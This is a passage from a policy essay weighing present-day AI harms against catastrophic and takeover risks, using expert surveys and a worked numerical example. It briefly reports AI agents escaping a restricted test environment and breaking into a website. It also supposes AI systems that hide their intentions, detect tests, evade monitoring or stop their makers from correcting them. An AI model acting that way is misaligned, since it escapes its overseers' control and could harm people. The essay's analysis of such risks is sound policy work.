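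He applies this to AI by dividing an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: the weight of evidence that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), the weight of evidence that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). From these he gets

belief = *C*

plausibility = *C* + *I*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

In one study, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%, a difference of 250 times. Lohn showed that the two groups could still agree completely about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, as in this hypothetical case:

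| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

Here the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. The sceptics think they have good reasons to expect no catastrophe, while the worried group thinks almost nothing is known. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and, separately, that it won't.

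The arithmetic is less reliable, as Lohn admits. Suppose two independent experts say they are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer reflects ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest reflects evidence against catastrophe, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine the answers. Plausibility is also a poor way to rank dangers, because it is close to 100% for anything that nobody has evidence against. Lohn thinks such high figures might justify stronger action on AI, but a government could make the same argument about many dangers it knows nothing about.

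His questions would be at least as useful if officials asked them about remedies. An official who hears that fairer hiring software reduces the risk of an AI takeover should ask how strong the evidence is for and against that claim. For most remedies for present-day harms, the evidence is weak in both directions.

### "How exactly would it kill us?"

Some sceptics argue that present harms should come first because catastrophic scenarios are poorly understood. Two days after Coxon's warning, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, made this case in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day. But even if they were hostile and nobody could unplug them, he wrote, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone do so with sophistication.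 He thought the best attempt was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but found its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing.

Marcus also thinks that a decade of such warnings has made matters worse, because investors take them as evidence of AI's power and give the companies more money. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) makes the related complaint that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready.

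His demand for a detailed path is partly unreasonable. A chess beginner can be almost certain of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move of the defeat, and the same could be true of people in a conflict with a much more capable AI system. The comparison supports the fear of losing control better than the fear of extinction, because checkmate requires trapping only one king, while killing everyone on Earth takes far more than winning most of the conflicts. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas an AI system would start with whatever machines and access people had given it.

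Marcus's objection is therefore strongest against the most extreme outcome and much weaker against other catastrophes. In Briefly's 2023 interview, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he himself imagined people using AI to cause chaos in the markets, a government wrongly blaming Russia, and the quarrel escalating into nuclear war. In that scenario, work against present-day forgery and fraud would help to prevent a catastrophe. Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus also expects AI to cause deaths and considers the companies' self-regulation inadequate.

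The more serious problem is that if nobody knows how a catastrophe would happen, nobody can be confident that it won't or say which present-day repairs would prevent it. Someone who thinks extinction scenarios are too vague to guide policy therefore can't also claim that reducing bias or fraud makes extinction less likely.

A better reason to put present harms first is that people know how to reduce some of them. Obermeyer and colleagues identified what was wrong with the hospital algorithm and tested a correction in a single study. By contrast, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon offered no project to shut down, no law to pass and no example of managers ignoring a warning. She still thought his message was valuable, partly because it might encourage others inside the companies to speak.

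Our poor understanding of catastrophic scenarios is a sound reason to spend most of a budget on known remedies for known harms, but not to spend nothing on the unknown ones, because research can help us understand them. In 2024 nobody could have said how to look for emergent misalignment, but by 2026 researchers had run dozens of experiments on it.

### No second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think lessons from present systems may be useless because the dangerous ones will differ in kind. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) reports Soares's view that AI's faults look small and correctable only while AI is "young and dumb", and that a mistake with far more powerful models would mean extinction. He compared the companies' current precautions to discussing seat belts while driving towards a cliff.

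The reasoning starts from how engineers usually make things safe, which is to build something, find out why it fails, and build a better one. This works only if people survive the failure and can still change the design. A system that could prevent its makers from correcting it would remove both conditions. Its makers would have to get it right the first time, using methods they had tested only on systems too weak to resist correction.

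This is a good reason not to trust a remedy just because it has worked so far, but it doesn't make earlier work worthless. Engineers can't repair most space probes after launch either, so they test every part on the ground. The value of those tests depends on how closely they resemble the conditions of the flight. Similarly, experiments on models that plan and can detect tests resemble a catastrophic scenario much more closely than repairs to a scoring program do.

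The argument also assumes that no informative failures will come before a catastrophe, but some already have. Forlini notes that public anxiety rose after OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's website. That was a small loss of control, and it led OpenAI to tighten its rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects larger warnings, with its median expert giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some panellists expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

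Soares could reply that the agents at OpenAI were too weak to stop anyone from switching them off, and that a system able to hide its intentions would give no warning. Experts also have a poor record of predicting which small faults matter, as with insecure code. The disagreement is then about whether people will have enough time to learn from the last survivable failure before the first fatal one.

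In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that AI systems will begin improving their own successors within two to ten years. They expect very fast growth rather than a sudden jump. They still think the present methods of monitoring and restricting models should work while AI is close to human ability, and could give people time to find methods for more capable systems. This is a modest form of transfer from present work to future risk, since today's methods do not work on the most dangerous systems themselves.

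An AI researcher took the argument further in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), writing that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true if extinction happens, but even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25% thinks humanity has a 75% chance of surviving. If it survives, whether societies can cope with attacks and unemployment will matter a great deal.

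### Setting "speculative" risks aside

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to distinguish dangers that governments should plan for from dangers that need more research first. They called a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further observation could settle the question. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, the risk was speculative in this sense, and more measurements resolved it. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative, because no observation today could rule it out. They considered catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the AI risks they discussed.

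The AI Futures Project replied that the distinction doesn't hold. People can't give nuclear war an objective probability either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could also determine whether one happens. The group accepts that AI is the harder case but considers the difference one of degree.

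Its researchers also recalled early March 2020, when some commentators treated a global COVID-19 pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China. Waiting for proof would have meant acting too late. The researchers acknowledged that some scares came to nothing, like the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but argued that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety.

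Suppose someone thinks the true chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The average is just over 0.5%, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that forecasters with very uncertain estimates have an incentive to report the high end of their range, but in a case like this, a number near the high end is correct.

But a government can't work out from the reply how much to spend or on what. Early in 2020, officials knew what a pandemic was and which measures slow the spread of a virus. With misaligned AI, they are also unsure about the remedies, some of which might increase the danger.

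### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much this uncertainty matters for the continuity claim. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10 percentage points, divided among takeover, misuse and accumulation, with no disaster counted twice. Suppose also that careful development of present-day systems reduces takeover risk by 5%, misuse risk by 30% and accumulation risk by 50%. It might also make AI products so much more attractive that companies deploy powerful systems sooner, as Nielsen feared. Suppose this adds 10% of the original takeover risk.

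| | Cut | Split A: risk | Split A: saved | Split B: risk | Split B: saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5% | 6 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Misuse | 30% | 2 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Accumulation | 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 10 | 1.90 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Effect of faster deployment | | | −0.60 | | −0.90 |
| Net saving | | | 1.30 | | −0.05 |

Without faster deployment, careful practice reduces the risk under both splits, but by more than twice as much under split A. With faster deployment, it still reduces the risk by 1.3 points under split A but slightly increases it under split B. The practice and the total risk are the same under both splits. Two people could therefore agree about every experiment on present-day models and still disagree about whether the work makes catastrophe more or less likely.

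If takeover accounts for *T* of the 10 points and the other two routes share the rest equally, the net saving is

4 − 0.45*T*

which reaches zero when *T* is about 8.9. So with these numbers careful practice does harm only if nearly all the risk comes from takeover. The result is sensitive to the other guesses too. Under split B, careful practice would still reduce the total risk if faster deployment added 9% to the takeover risk instead of 10%.

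No one has measured any of these quantities. The Delphi study comes closest, because its experts also estimated each risk if governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. On average, they expected such efforts to lower the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%, and from misalignment from about 17% to 9%. Each is a relative cut of nearly half, far more than the 5% for takeover in the example.

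These estimates don't settle the question. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and presumably most imagined measures against the risk in question. They didn't ask the experts how far fixing discrimination or flattery would reduce the danger from misalignment. The larger risks may also have shown larger reductions only because they started higher. Nor can the study be used to divide the risk between routes, because its categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

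### Measures that help under most splits

A government can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing measures that work against several routes and don't speed up deployment. In the example, a measure that cut the risk from every route by 5% without speeding up deployment would lower the total risk by half a point under any split. That is a smaller reduction than careful practice achieves under split A, but the measure never increases the risk.

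Protecting models from theft is probably one such measure. Criminals or a hostile state could misuse a stolen model, and the same protections would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. Repairing neglected weaknesses in hospitals and power grids is another. Neither measure is likely to attract many new customers, because neither makes a chatbot more pleasant to use.

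Independent investigators with access to companies' internal records could examine a biased decision system, a successful fraud or a model that evaded monitoring. Their findings would gradually replace some of the invented numbers with real ones. Researchers should test each repair on more capable models before anyone relies on it, and companies should keep their other precautions even when the results look good.

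The value of measures that slow AI development depends more on where the risk comes from. They are very valuable if most of it comes from takeover, and less so if it comes from existing models that criminals already have. But these measures may hold back less research than people assume. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, points out that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would affect only research on very large language models, and not the systems that drive cars or predict the shapes of proteins. He doesn't believe in superintelligence, but he regards the present harms of that research as avoidable results of reckless experiments. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction could therefore support slowing the same companies that Soares wants to stop.

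The cheaper measures don't require agreement about how likely a catastrophe is. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Even if the experts' estimate is a hundred times too high, a 0.1% chance of an event that kills a million people still means an expected thousand deaths, which is enough to justify securing the models and paying some inspectors. A government would need much better evidence than anyone has produced so far to justify closing an industry.
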